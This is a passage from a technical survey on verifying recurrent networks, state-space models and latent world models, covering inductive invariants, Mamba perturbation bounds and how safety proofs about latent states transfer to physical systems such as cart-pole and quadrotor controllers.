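The invariant method needs only one copy. It turns the memory into an ordinary input $m$ and adds the step number $t$ as a further input. If $m$ could take any value, so could the output, so the method restricts $m$ with a candidate invariant:

$$m \le 3(t-1)$$

The state is now the pair $(m, t)$, and the proof has the usual three parts:

1. **Start:** at $t = 1$ the memory is 0, and the bound is $3 \times 0 = 0$.
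2. **Step:** if $m \le 3(t-1)$ and $x \le 3$, then $m + x \le 3t$. Since $3t$ is positive, the new memory is still at most $3t$ after the ReLU. It belongs to step $t+1$, where the bound is $3((t+1)-1) = 3t$.
3. **Claim:** for $t \le 5$ the memory is at most 12, so the output is at most 15.

A network verifier can check the step and the claim with two queries, each on a single copy of the network. The bound in this example is exact, since five inputs of 3 give an output of 15.

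The proof establishes nothing useful about an unlimited run. The bound $3(t-1)$ holds at every step, but it eventually exceeds any fixed limit, and so does the memory if every input is 3. Six such inputs already bring the memory to 18. No constant bound $c$ can be inductive here, because a memory of $c$ can lead to $c + 3$.

### Searching for the slope

With the template $m \le \alpha(t-1)$, a program can look for the slope $\alpha$ by binary search. Suppose it starts with the range from 0 to 8:

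- It tries 4. The step check passes, but at $t = 5$ the bound allows a memory of 16 and an output of 19. The bound is too loose, so the program lowers the slope.
- It tries 2. The step check fails, because the first input can raise the memory from 0 to 3. The bound is too tight, so the program raises the slope.
- It tries 3, and both checks pass.

Any slope of at least 3 and below 3.25 would have worked. If the remaining range becomes very narrow and no slope has worked, the program stops. The claim may then be false, or a straight line may be the wrong shape for the bound.

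A straight-line bound on memory can fail even for a very simple network. In an appendix, Jacoby and colleagues add a second unit, which adds the first unit's output to its own memory, and claim that the final output stays below 60 for five steps. The second unit's largest possible outputs are 3, 9, 18, 30 and 45, so the claim is true. They bound the second memory by $9(t-1)$, which is also true for five steps but isn't inductive. At $t = 4$ it allows a memory of 27, the first unit can add 12, and the total of 39 exceeds the next bound, 36.

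The linear bound passes the step check up to the fifth step only if its slope is at least 12. The bound then allows a final output of $48 + 15 = 63$, which is too loose to prove the claim. The curve $3t(t-1)/2$ passes the check and gives the exact limit of 45, but most network verifiers accept only linear constraints.

### Why two coupled units need their bounds together

When two units in the same layer read each other's memories, the program can't choose their slopes one at a time. Consider this pair, modelled on an example by Jacoby and colleagues:

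$$a' = \text{ReLU}(a + b - x), \qquad b' = \text{ReLU}(b - a + x)$$

Both memories start at 0, the inputs again lie between −3 and 3, and the bounds have to hold after each of the first three steps. Neither memory can be negative, so only the upper bounds need a search.

| Slope for $a$ | Slope for $b$ | Result of the step check |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | $b$ fails, because the first input can raise it to 3 |
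| 8 | 3 | $a$ fails at $t = 3$, because $16 + 6 + 3 = 25$ exceeds 24 |
| 9 | 3 | both pass |

The slope of 8 for $a$ was large enough until the repair of $b$. With a slope of 3 for $b$, the slope for $a$ must be at least three times the number of steps, so a proof for 20 steps needs a slope of at least 60 for $a$.

RnnVerify, the tool built by Jacoby and colleagues, therefore finds all the slopes in a layer at once. It writes the conditions as a mixed-integer linear program and solves for the tightest bounds that satisfy all of them. The program must include every step up to the horizon, but only for one layer at a time, so it is much smaller than the unrolled network. The verifier Marabou then checks the proposed invariant separately. If the invariant holds but doesn't prove the claim, RnnVerify solves the program again with tighter limits on the slopes.

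### A memory that shrinks at each step

A small change to the first network makes an unlimited proof possible. Suppose the unit halves its memory before adding the input:

$$m' = \text{ReLU}(m/2 + x)$$

The candidate "at most 5" is false, and so can't be proved, because three inputs of 3 produce the memories 3, 4.5 and 5.25. The candidate "at most 6" is inductive, because half of at most 6 is at most 3, and adding an input of at most 3 gives at most 6 again. This bound doesn't depend on $t$, so it holds at every time step.

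The number 6 is the largest input divided by the fraction of the memory lost at each step, $3/(1 - 0.5)$. Repeated inputs of 3 bring the memory as close to 6 as we like, so no smaller bound holds. The candidate "at most 7" leaves a margin of 0.5 for rounding error.

A linear bound is too loose for this unit. The smallest slope that passes the step check is 3, because the first input can be 3. At step 180, this bound allows a memory of 537, although the memory never exceeds 6 in any run.

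### The experiment with speaker recognition

Jacoby and colleagues tested RnnVerify on six networks trained to recognise which of 20 people is speaking. Each had about 220 neurons, but only two to eight had memory. Most of the others were in the five ordinary layers that followed.

Each of the 25 inputs was a vector of 40 numbers, repeated at every step, and each number could change by up to 0.01. The property to prove was that the second-ranked speaker could not overtake the first at the final step. Testing every length from 2 to 20 steps gave 2,850 queries. RnnVerify proved 1,919 of them and left 931 inconclusive. The median time was 5.39 seconds, but the slowest query took 5,701 seconds. The queries compare only the top two speakers, so a proof doesn't rule out the third-ranked speaker taking the lead.

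On another, smaller network, RnnVerify proved a claim about 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while an unrolling tool had not finished after 24 hours.

The number of proofs, out of 25 for each entry, fell sharply as the number of memory units increased:

| Memory units | 3 steps | 6 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2, then 2 in a second layer | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
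| 4 | 25 | 24 | 14 | 12 |
| 4, then 2 in a second layer | 25 | 17 | 16 | 15 |
| 4, then 4 in a second layer | 25 | 25 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Jacoby and colleagues attribute the failures at longer horizons to the linear bounds, which keep rising with $t$ although the real values usually don't. The halving unit has the same problem. Coupling probably makes it worse, since slopes that depend on each other may have to rise with the horizon, as they did for $a$ and $b$. The method avoids the extra computation of unrolling, but in this experiment it worked reliably only when each layer had two memory units.

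### Gated memories

These networks used the plainest kind of memory, and Jacoby and colleagues left the more common gated kinds for later work. In a gated recurrent unit, or GRU, the network computes a number $z$ between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the old memory it keeps:

$$m' = z\,m + (1 - z)\,c$$

Here $c$ is a new value between −1 and 1. If the old memory is also between −1 and 1, so is the weighted average of the two, whatever the network's weights and inputs. The box from −1 to 1 in every coordinate is therefore an inductive invariant.

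Dreamer's recurrent memory is of this type, so we know without running a verifier that it stays inside the box for any number of steps. But this proof excludes only memories that the network obviously could never produce. Any region of memory that represents "on the stairs" lies inside the box, so a useful invariant has to be a smaller set that leaves that region out.

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) has no such automatic limit of 1. Its cell computes $m' = f\,m + i\,c$, where $f$ and $i$ are separate gates between 0 and 1. If $f$ never exceeds 0.9, then "at most 10 in size" is inductive, because $0.9 \times 10 + 1 = 10$. If $f$ can reach 0.99, the same argument only gives a bound of 100. With bounded inputs, $f$ always has some limit below 1, but that limit may be so close to 1 that the bound on $m$ is useless.

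Control engineers study this question as input-to-state stability, which means roughly that bounded inputs keep the state bounded and that the effect of the starting state dies out. *Infinity-norm-based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory networks* (2025) gives a condition on an LSTM's weights that guarantees this stability. *Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (2025) finds an invariant set for the LSTM's state and uses it to relax an earlier condition, so more networks qualify. A stable network can still fail these conditions. *Luré-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025) criticises the corresponding conditions for GRUs as conservative because they rely on worst-case bounds. A network that meets such a condition may still enter a forbidden region, because stability limits how large the state can get but not which states it visits within that limit.

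Other researchers still verify sequences of fixed length. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) starts with bound propagation and splits selected neurons when that fails. The tests covered plain recurrent networks with 16 to 128 hidden units over 8 to 45 steps, and LSTMs with 4 to 32 units over one to seven steps. For a plain network with 64 tanh units, bound propagation failed on all 50 test images, and splitting verified 30 of them at 8 steps but only 4 at 32. For an LSTM with 8 units, splitting verified 38 of the 49 images on which bound propagation had failed at two steps, and 15 of 50 at seven. A fixed number of splits removes a smaller share of the error as the sequence gets longer.

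### State-space models

A state-space model updates its memory by multiplying it by a matrix and adding a term computed from the input. These models have become an alternative to attention for long sequences, but *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) described their formal verification as largely unexplored.

The linear kind, with a fixed matrix $A$, allows the same argument as the halving unit. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, uses it for a classifier of toxic comments with eight state variables that reads 64 steps. Let $\lVert A \rVert$ be the largest sum of absolute values in any row of $A$, and define $\lVert B \rVert$ similarly for the matrix $B$ that multiplies the input. If every input number changes by at most $\delta$ and $\lVert A \rVert < 1$, no state variable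 ever changes by more than

$$\frac{\delta\,\lVert B \rVert}{1 - \lVert A \rVert}$$

With $\delta = 3$, $\lVert B \rVert = 1$ and $\lVert A \rVert = 0.5$, this is again 6. Thapliyal added a training penalty that pushes $\lVert A \rVert$ below 1, and the share of examples whose label provably stays the same under every permitted change rose from 41% to 59%. He also tested a larger model for detecting attempts to make a language model misbehave, but the theorem doesn't cover this detector.

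The paper also claims that the change grows without limit whenever $\lVert A \rVert$ is 1 or more, which isn't true in general. Suppose one unit stores the current input and a second stores twice the first unit's old value. Then $\lVert A \rVert$ is 2, but if the inputs lie between −3 and 3, the first unit never exceeds 3 in absolute value and the second never exceeds 6.

Mamba, a widely used state-space model, is harder to analyse because the multiplier depends on the input. Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, write the update of one memory number as

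$$h' = A\,h + (1 - A)\,c, \qquad A = e^{-\lambda\Delta}$$

The rate $\lambda$ is fixed, and the network computes the timescale $\Delta$ and the target $c$ from the input. Since $A$ is always between 0 and 1, the update is a weighted average of the old memory and the target, as in the GRU. If every target has size at most $M$ and the memory starts within that limit, the memory never exceeds it. The halving unit's update has the same form before the ReLU, with $A = 1/2$ and targets $2x$ of size at most 6.

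The limit $M$ holds for any raw input because each Mamba block first applies layer normalisation to its input. With 64 coordinates, each normalised value is at most $\sqrt{63} \approx 7.9$ in size before a fixed scaling and shift. Applying interval arithmetic to the scaling, the shift and the rest of the block then gives $M$.

Humphries and Midgley then ask how far apart two runs can drift if their inputs differ slightly. Suppose the targets differ by at most $\eta$ and the timescales by at most a factor of $e^\rho$. They prove that the gap $g$ between the two memories satisfies

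$$g' \le A\,g + (1 - A)\,E, \qquad E = \eta + 2M(e^\rho - 1)$$

The right side is again a weighted average, so a gap that starts at 0 never exceeds $E$. If $M = 1$, the targets are equal, and the timescales differ by 1%, then the gap is at most 0.02 after any number of steps. Earlier bounds grew with the length of the sequence unless the timescale had a lower limit.

Bounds of this kind have been computed for a small model trained on one day of stock-market orders, with two blocks of 2,048 of these memory numbers each. The bounds on each block's output hold for sequences of any length, but they are between 300,000 and 3 million times as large as the changes that gradient attacks found on sequences of up to 5,000 steps. Most of the excess comes from covering every possible input. For small changes around one recorded input, a separate bound was at most 12.7 times the largest change found.

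The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic. In the less precise number formats common on graphics processors, $A$ can round to exactly 1. The memory may then add new inputs without shrinking what it already holds, like the first network in this section, and the proof no longer applies. The theorem does not cover the newer Mamba-3 either, whose multipliers are complex numbers.

### When the agent's actions affect its inputs

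All these proofs let the inputs vary freely within a range. An agent's actions influence what it observes next, and including that influence can make it possible to prove safety for any number of steps. Suppose the action of the network that adds up its inputs guarantees that the next input is zero or negative whenever the memory is 6 or more. Then "at most 9" is inductive, because the memory rises by at most 3 when it is below 6 and doesn't rise otherwise.

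If the surroundings respond one step late, this bound fails, because a memory just below 9 can still receive one more input of 3. The state must then also include the previous memory, and the invariant becomes "at most 12, and at most 9 if the previous memory was below 6". For a real agent, the invariant likewise has to relate the memory to the relevant parts of the surroundings.

Humphries and Midgley cite a 2025 method by Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti that searches for an inductive invariant for agents with memory by repeating the step up to a depth limit. The corresponding analysis for Mamba is still incomplete. *Mamba Sequence Modeling meets Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses a Mamba model inside a controller to predict a system's behaviour and outlines how to bound the network's sensitivity to its inputs, but leaves a full stability proof to future work.

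## Carrying a proof about the latent model over to the physical system

A proof about latent states, such as a bound on a network's memory, doesn't establish that a delivery robot stays off the stairs. The latent model may predict the wrong next latent state, so the running agent can leave a set that the model never leaves. The encoder may also map a safe and an unsafe physical state to the same latent state, so the agent can be unsafe while inside the proven set. We can measure each problem by the margin it requires on the barrier function, but sometimes no finite margin is large enough.

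The physical state is $x$, its latent state is $E(x)$, and the next physical state is $f(x)$ when the controller picks its action from $E(x)$. The model predicts that the latent state $z$ is followed by $f_z(z)$. The number $h(x)$ measures true safety and is negative exactly when $x$ is forbidden. For example, $h(x)$ could be the distance to the stairs minus 0.3 metres. The latent barrier $\phi(z)$ is the function $B$ of the earlier sections with its sign reversed to match $h$, so the latent invariant is the set where $\phi \ge 0$.

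### The margin for prediction error

Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, worked out what prediction error costs. Their result uses three numbers:

- $\gamma$ is the largest distance between the true next latent state and the predicted one: $\lVert E(f(x)) - f_z(E(x)) \rVert \le \gamma$ for every physical state $x$ in the region considered.
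- $L$ is the steepest slope of the barrier, so $\phi$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance.
- $\alpha$, above 0 and at most 1, is the decay rate in the latent proof, which establishes $\phi(f_z(z)) \ge (1-\alpha)\,\phi(z)$. In the earlier notation, $\alpha$ is $1 - \lambda$.

The true next latent state is within $\gamma$ of the prediction, so its barrier value is at most $L\gamma$ lower than the predicted value:

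$$\phi(E(f(x))) \;\ge\; \phi(f_z(E(x))) - L\gamma \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,\phi(E(x)) - L\gamma$$

Now let $\sigma = L\gamma/\alpha$, and suppose that $\phi(E(x)) \ge -\sigma$. Since $L\gamma = \alpha\sigma$, the right-hand side is at least $-(1-\alpha)\sigma - \alpha\sigma = -\sigma$. The physical system therefore never leaves the set where $\phi(E(x)) \ge -\sigma$. This set is slightly larger than the one in the latent proof because its barrier threshold is lower by the margin $\sigma$.

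If $L = 1$, $\gamma = 0.02$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the margin is 0.2, ten times the error of a single step. Errors can add up over many steps, but the decay pulls the state back, and the two effects balance at $-\sigma$. With $\alpha = 0$, nothing pulls the state back. For example, a model that rotates the state without shrinking it keeps every disc invariant, but if the real system also drifts outward by 0.01 units per step, the real state eventually leaves any such disc.

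The derivation uses the step condition at latent states where $\phi$ is between $-\sigma$ and 0, outside the original invariant. Wooding and colleagues could drop the condition there because they assumed exact dynamics. With an inexact model, the condition is needed there to bring the state back.

In an example from Lutkus and colleagues, two cars must stay at least 4.5 units apart. One car holds a constant velocity, and the controller steers the other. The system has six variables, but the encoder keeps only three, the cars' relative position and the controlled car's heading. The example runs in continuous time, where $\gamma$ bounds an error in velocity and the margin is again $L\gamma/\alpha$. An unmodelled disturbance can change the controlled car's velocity by up to 1, so $\gamma = 1$. The barrier has slope $L = 1$, and $\alpha = 2$, so the margin is 0.5 and the controller uses the barrier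 "distance minus 5".

With $\alpha = 2$, the controller must keep the growth rate of the predicted distance $d$ at or above $-2(d - 5)$. At a distance of 4.5 that rate is 1, which exactly offsets the worst disturbance, so the cars never get closer than that. In a simulation where the disturbance always pushed the cars together, the controlled car reached its goal and kept its distance from the other car.

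In this example, Lutkus and colleagues chose the encoder by hand and assumed the limit on the disturbance. They also trained an encoder that compresses the four variables of a cart with a balancing pole into two, and applied the matching theorem for stability. They estimated a prediction error of only 0.0183, but the certificate's slope of 25.6 and decay rate of 0.15 together multiply that error by about 170, giving a margin of 3.13. The argument works only up to a certificate value of 6.71, so the margin takes up almost half of the available range. They obtained these numbers by evaluating the functions on a grid over regions estimated from simulated runs, which they say does not rigorously verify the system.

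### Physical states that share a latent state

The margin $\sigma$ limits how low the latent barrier can fall on the physical system, but it does not by itself limit $h$, because physical states in the same fiber share a barrier value and may differ in true safety. Lutkus and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the enlarged set clear of every fiber that contains an unsafe state. Mootz and colleagues instead measure how much safety can vary within a fiber.

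They pick one reachable reference state $x_z$ in each fiber and define the fiber defect as

$$D(z) = \sup\,\{\, h(x_z) - h(x) \;:\; x \text{ reachable},\ E(x) = z \,\}$$

The defect is the largest amount by which the safety measure $h$ can fall below its value at the reference state. Suppose a pan must not exceed 72 °C, $h$ is 72 minus the temperature, and one camera image fits any temperature from 60 to 70 °C. If the reference is 65 °C, then $h$ is 7 there and 2 in the worst case, so the defect is 5. If the encoder keeps everything that $h$ depends on, the defect is 0, however much else it discards. This is true for the two cars because their relative position determines the distance between them.

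The transfer bound combines the two margins. It assumes that the defect never exceeds some finite $\bar D$ on any reachable fiber, and that the barrier does not overstate the safety of the reference states, so $\phi(z) \le h(x_z)$. Take any state $x$ on a run that starts where $\phi(E(x)) \ge -\sigma$, and let $z = E(x)$. Then:

1. $h(x) \ge h(x_z) - D(z)$, by the definition of the defect.
2. $h(x_z) \ge \phi(z)$, by the assumption about the reference states.
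3. $\phi(z) \ge -\sigma$, by the result about prediction error.

Together these give

$$h(x) \;\ge\; \phi(z) - D(z) \;\ge\; -(\sigma + \bar D)$$

Mootz and colleagues prove this in continuous time, but the same three steps work in discrete time because they concern a single moment.

The definition of $D$ refers to the reachable states, which nobody knows in advance. Replacing them with a larger set is sound, but it can only increase the defect. If the engineer can prove only that the pan never exceeds 90 °C, the defect is 25, even if no run exceeds 70 °C.

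Lost information can also cause prediction error. Suppose a full and an empty bottle have the same latent state, and tilting them produces latent states 1 unit apart. A model that makes one prediction per latent state must be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the bottles, so $\gamma$ is at least 0.5. The fiber defect covers the remaining case, in which two states with the same latent state differ in safety and the difference may not appear in the latent states that follow.

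### Shifting the barrier and checking it again

The bound $-(\sigma + \bar D)$ is zero only if both margins are zero. Otherwise it is negative, so it limits how unsafe the system can become but doesn't prove that the system is safe. To obtain a safety proof, the engineer subtracts both margins from the barrier and uses

$$\psi(z) = \phi(z) - (\sigma + \bar D)$$

as the barrier that the controller has to respect. If $\psi$ satisfies the step condition, the result about prediction error gives $\psi \ge -\sigma$ on every run, which means $\phi \ge \bar D$. By the transfer bound, $h$ is then at least 0. The set of physical states where $\phi(E(x)) \ge \bar D$ is an inductive invariant of the physical system, provided it contains the starting states.

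The step condition for $\psi$ does not follow from the one for $\phi$. For example, suppose the latent state is a single number with the step $z' = 0.5z + 0.4$ and the barrier $\phi(z) = 1 - z$. The set $z \le 1$ is closed under this step, because 1 leads to 0.9. If the margins add up to 0.4, the shifted barrier is $0.6 - z$, but the set $z \le 0.6$ isn't closed, because 0.6 leads to 0.7. The state always settles at 0.8, where the original barrier is 0.2, less than the 0.4 needed for the margins. The engineer therefore has to change the controller, improve the model or keep more information in the encoder.

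The engineer also has to recheck the starting states, because the proof doesn't cover any that lie in the strip the shift removed.

### A hidden coordinate

Mootz and colleagues illustrate the bound with a system that has two coordinates and an encoder that keeps only the first, so $z = x_1$. The system moves in continuous time, and the controller does nothing:

$$\dot x_1 = 0, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_1 - a x_2$$

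The true safety function is $h = 1 - x_1 - 0.5x_2$, and the latent barrier is $\phi(z) = 1 - z$. The visible coordinate stays at its initial value of 0.5, so the latent barrier also stays at 0.5. The latent model is exact, and $\sigma = 0$. The hidden coordinate starts anywhere between $-0.5$ and 0.8.

With $a = 0.8$, the hidden coordinate moves towards $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$, so it never exceeds its largest starting value, 0.8. With $x_2 = 0$ as the reference, the defect is $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. The transfer bound gives $h \ge 0.5 - 0.4 = 0.1$, and the run that starts at 0.8 has $h = 0.1$ at the start. The system is safe, but its clearance is only a fifth of the 0.5 computed from the latent barrier.

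The outcome depends on how strongly the hidden coordinate contracts:

| Contraction rate $a$ | Limit on $x_2$ | Latent barrier | Worst true safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 or less | none | 0.5 | no lower limit |

At a rate of 0.25, the defect is finite and the transfer bound holds, yet the system becomes unsafe. With a defect of 1, the bound guarantees safety only if the latent barrier is at least 1, and here it is 0.5.

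In this small system we can solve for $x_2$. For harder systems, Mootz and colleagues bound the hidden part using its dynamics. Suppose the hidden part starts within $V_0$ of zero and contracts at rate $a$, while the visible part pushes it with a strength of at most $\kappa$. Then, as with the halving memory unit, it stays within a fixed distance of zero, here $V_0 + \kappa/a$. Two states in the same fiber are therefore at most $2(V_0 + \kappa/a)$ apart, and multiplying this distance by how fast $h$ can change within a fiber gives a bound on the defect.

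This bound can be loose. In the example with $a = 0.8$, it gives a distance of $0.8 + 0.5/0.8 = 1.425$ from zero, a fiber at most 2.85 wide, and a defect of at most 1.425, while the actual defect is 0.4. An engineer who had only this bound could not prove that the system is safe.

### When no certificate exists

If the hidden coordinate is unstable, it can defeat every latent certificate. Mootz and colleagues prove this with two runs of the same system. Let $a = -1$, so the hidden coordinate grows, and start both runs with $x_1 = 0$:

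- In run A, $x_2$ starts at 0 and stays there. True safety is 1 forever.
- In run B, $x_2$ starts at 0.1 and grows as $0.1e^t$. True safety is $1 - 0.05e^t$, which is negative after about 3 units of time and about $-6.4$ after 5.

The latent state is 0 throughout both runs, so any controller that receives only latent states takes the same actions in both. A certificate is a function of the latent state that never exceeds the true safety value $h$ at any reachable state. Its value at $z = 0$ would have to be at most $h$ at every point of run B, but $h$ has no lower bound on that run, so no certificate exists.

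A runtime monitor that reads only latent states and actions must give the same answer for both of these runs, because its input is identical in each, even if it stores the whole history. Comparing the model's predictions with the next latent state doesn't help either, because the latent model is exact and the error is zero in both runs. Only a different encoder or another sensor can distinguish them.

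The proof requires that the hidden direction never affects the latent state, that it is unstable, and that true safety falls without limit along it. Mootz and colleagues show that the third condition is necessary by changing the safety function to $h = 1 - x_1 - 0.5\tanh(x_2)$. The hidden coordinate still grows forever, but it can now lower $h$ by at most 0.5. The function $0.5 - z$ is therefore a certificate, and keeping $z$ at or below 0.5 keeps the system safe.

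A certificate in this sense may still be useless. If the hidden coordinate can lower $h$ by up to 2 instead of 0.5, then $-1 - z$ never overstates safety, so it is a certificate. Its value at $z = 0$ is $-1$, and run B becomes unsafe there while run A stays safe. The two runs still have identical latent histories, so a controller has to treat $z = 0$ as forbidden or accept the risk. No certificate exists when safety falls without limit, but a latent state is already unusable when its fiber contains both safe and unsafe states.

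If the hidden coordinate $x_2$ influences the latent state $x_1$ even slightly, the history does contain information about $x_2$. For example, if $\dot x_1 = u + c\,x_2$, where $u$ is the control, then $x_2 = (\dot x_1 - u)/c$. With $c = 0.01$, this formula multiplies every measurement error by 100. Mootz and colleagues leave open how the required observation time and the sensitivity to noise grow as $c$ approaches zero.

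For linear systems, an engineer can test for the problem before training a controller or a barrier:

1. Find all directions in the physical state that never affect the latent state, now or later.
2. Among these, find the directions that grow over time.
3. Check whether $h$ changes along any of them.

The defect is finite if $h$ doesn't change along any growing hidden direction; otherwise, no continuous certificate exists. The theorem assumes a linear formula for $h$, bounded starting states, a visible part that stays bounded, and no hidden direction exactly on the border between growth and decay. The nonexistence result also requires some run on which $h$ does not rise forever, with a small ball of starting states around it.

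This can easily happen with a pole balanced on a cart. Suppose the encoder keeps the pole's angle and angular velocity but drops the cart's position and velocity. In the frictionless equations, the pole's motion does not depend on where the cart is, so the latent model can be exact. Mootz and colleagues simulated two runs with the same tilted pole. In one, the cart started at rest in the middle of the track. In the other, it started 1.5 metres from the middle, moving at 0.5 metres per second. The latent histories were identical, but the carts left the track at opposite ends, one after 9.0 seconds and the other after 1.8.

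### Why training for prediction does not solve this

A model trained to predict well can still discard information that matters. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a common type of world model, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A JEPA learns to predict its own next latent state and does not reconstruct images. Prediction would be trivial if the encoder mapped every input to the same point, so the training loss also rewards latent states that are spread out like a bell curve.

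Suppose one physical coordinate doubles at each step and another halves, independently of each other. If the encoder keeps only the halving coordinate, the model can predict the next latent state perfectly. If that coordinate also follows a bell curve in the training data, rescaling it satisfies the spreading term. The loss is then minimal, even though the encoder has dropped the only coordinate that can grow without bound.

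Their remedy is to train the model to infer the agent's actions between two latent states several steps apart. They prove that, for linear systems with sufficiently varied actions, an encoder that allows the actions to be recovered exactly keeps every direction the actions can reach in that many steps. In a simulated cart-and-pole task, a standard linear controller designed from the learned latent model balanced the pole in all ten trials with this addition and in none of ten without it. Planners that searched over whole action sequences succeeded in at least nine of ten trials either way, so the encoders trained without the addition had not lost all the relevant information.

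The remedy preserves information about what the agent's actions can change, which may not include the hazard. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* describes a test with a world model trained this way. A ball rolls through a maze containing a randomly placed block that is visible to the camera. The test used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, chosen so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. The latent states of the two scenes were typically about 0.001% as far apart as those of unrelated scenes. The ball's actions can't move the block, so training the encoder to make actions recoverable does little to make it record the block's position.

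Adding safety labels to the world model's training barely helped. When the latent states were sorted into 100 groups by similarity, 98% of the pairs still had both scenes in the same group. A separate encoder trained only on safety labels reduced this to 9%. The paper also notes that the fiber defect is limited in practice because computing it requires the true state. With yes-or-no safety labels, the defect is 1 if even one fiber contains both safe and unsafe states, so it can't show which of two flawed encoders is better. The paper instead counts the groups of labelled examples that contain both.

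An encoder cannot preserve information that the sensors never measured. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. A safety filter trained with an ordinary colour camera failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials, while a filter that also had an infrared camera lifted it every time.

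They then trained a third model to predict infrared images from colour images alone. It lifted the pan in all 20 trials using only the colour camera. Their measure of how much the encoding reveals about current safety did not improve, so the model still couldn't distinguish a hot pan from a slightly cooler one. It intervened earlier than the filter with the infrared camera, and at more varied temperatures. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model had learned that lifting the pan reduces the danger, which is useful even when the controller lacks the exact temperature. A large fiber defect also requires acting early, since the controller has to allow for the hottest pan that fits the image.

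### Estimating both margins for learned encoders

Mootz and colleagues tested whether the margins distinguish good encoders from bad ones. They trained small networks to compress the four variables of the cart and pole into two latent numbers. All the networks learned to predict the latent motion and to imitate an expert controller. Half were also trained to make the cart's position recoverable from the latent state by a linear formula. Each variant was trained with 30 random seeds. A state was forbidden if the cart was more than 2 metres from the middle of the track.

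Both variants imitated the expert equally well. They excluded one plain encoder because its controller drove the cart off the track, which left 29. The estimates for the rest were:

| | Plain encoders | Encoders trained to keep cart position |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the recovered cart position | 0.139 m | 0.006 m |
| Prediction error $\gamma$, average | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Margin $\sigma$, average | 0.195 | 0.345 |
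| Fiber defect, median | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders with a non-empty safe region | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

The safe region in the last row contains the latent states where the barrier value is at least the sum of the two margins. The barrier is 1 in the middle of the track and 0 at the ends, minus a small correction so that it never overstates safety at a recorded state. For a typical plain encoder, the margins add up to about 1.0, which uses up the barrier's whole range. For the other variant, they add up to about 0.38, which leaves a corridor around the middle of the track.

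The two variants had estimated defects that didn't overlap, but prediction error did not distinguish them. It varied widely within both variants and was higher on average for the encoders that kept the cart's position. An engineer who chose the encoder with the lowest prediction error might therefore choose one for which the bound proves nothing.

The count of 29 depends on the decay rate $\alpha$, which the designer chooses. The table uses $\alpha = 4$. At rates of 1, 2 and 8, the safe region was non-empty for 3, 19 and 30 of the 30 encoders, respectively. The count for the plain encoders was 0 at every rate.

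None of this certifies an encoder, because Mootz and colleagues estimated $\gamma$, the defect and the correction from recorded runs, and any of them could be larger at a state that no run visited. They estimated the defect partly by comparing recorded states whose latent states were close but not equal, and partly by searching along a fiber for states with lower safety. The search can miss parts of the fiber and can include states that the system never reaches. They did not build a controller that enforces the shifted barrier, so they have not shown that the system would stay in the safe region.

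The setting is also much easier than that of a robot with a camera. The encoders received the true physical state as input, and training used exact positions and velocities. The theory covers encoders that depend only on the current state. Mootz and colleagues say that extending it to world models with recurrent memory or discrete codes, such as Dreamer, is an open problem.

All 59 remaining controllers kept the cart on the track in the test runs, so the experiment shows only that this bound can't be used to prove the plain encoders safe, not that they behave dangerously. The excluded encoder gives some reason to take the missing guarantee seriously, because on its failed run the cart reached the end of the track while the latent barrier still had a value of 0.26.

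### Checking a set of latent states

So far the encoder has received an exact input. A real robot estimates its state from noisy sensors, and checking the barrier at the estimate alone can miss danger nearby. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Points to Sets*, enclose all the physical states that fit the measurements in a zonotope and pass this set through the encoder by bound propagation. The result is a zonotope of latent states with centre $c$ and vectors $g_1, \dots, g_m$. For a linear barrier $\phi(z) = w \cdot z + b$, its lowest value on that set is

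$$w \cdot c + b - \sum_j |w \cdot g_j|$$

For example, let $\phi(z) = z_1 - z_2$, with the centre at $(0.3, 0.1)$ and the vectors $(0.1, 0)$ and $(0, 0.15)$. The barrier is 0.2 at the centre, so checking only that point would accept the state. The barrier's lowest value over the whole set is $0.2 - 0.1 - 0.15 = -0.05$, so checking the set rejects the state.

Wu and colleagues simulated a quadrotor that carries a load on a rod through a gate. The encoder compresses the system's 16 state variables into eight. Three linear barriers cover vertical clearance, sideways clearance and the swing of the load. The controller with set-based checks got through the gate in all five test scenarios. The controller that checked a single point succeeded once, and the one with a fixed safety margin of 0.031 succeeded twice. Five runs are too few to estimate success rates, but the recorded barrier values help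 explain the failures. In 135 of 3,324 checks, the barrier was positive at the estimated state but negative somewhere in the set.

One fixed margin also worked badly because the recorded gap between the point value and the lowest value varied widely, averaging 0.070 for vertical clearance and 0.006 for the load's swing. A margin of 0.031 is too small for the first and five times too large for the second, where it restricts the controller needlessly. Computing the exact gap at each step is fast enough for flight, since the whole control step took 0.92 of the 20 milliseconds available.

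Mootz and colleagues distinguish sensor uncertainty from the fiber defect. A better sensor shrinks the set of states that fit the measurements, but it doesn't shrink a fiber, because the encoder discards the same information however accurate its input is. The set-based check also assumes the barriers are correct. Wu and colleagues obtained their barriers by fitting linear formulas to recorded data, so a positive barrier value might still overstate the true clearance.

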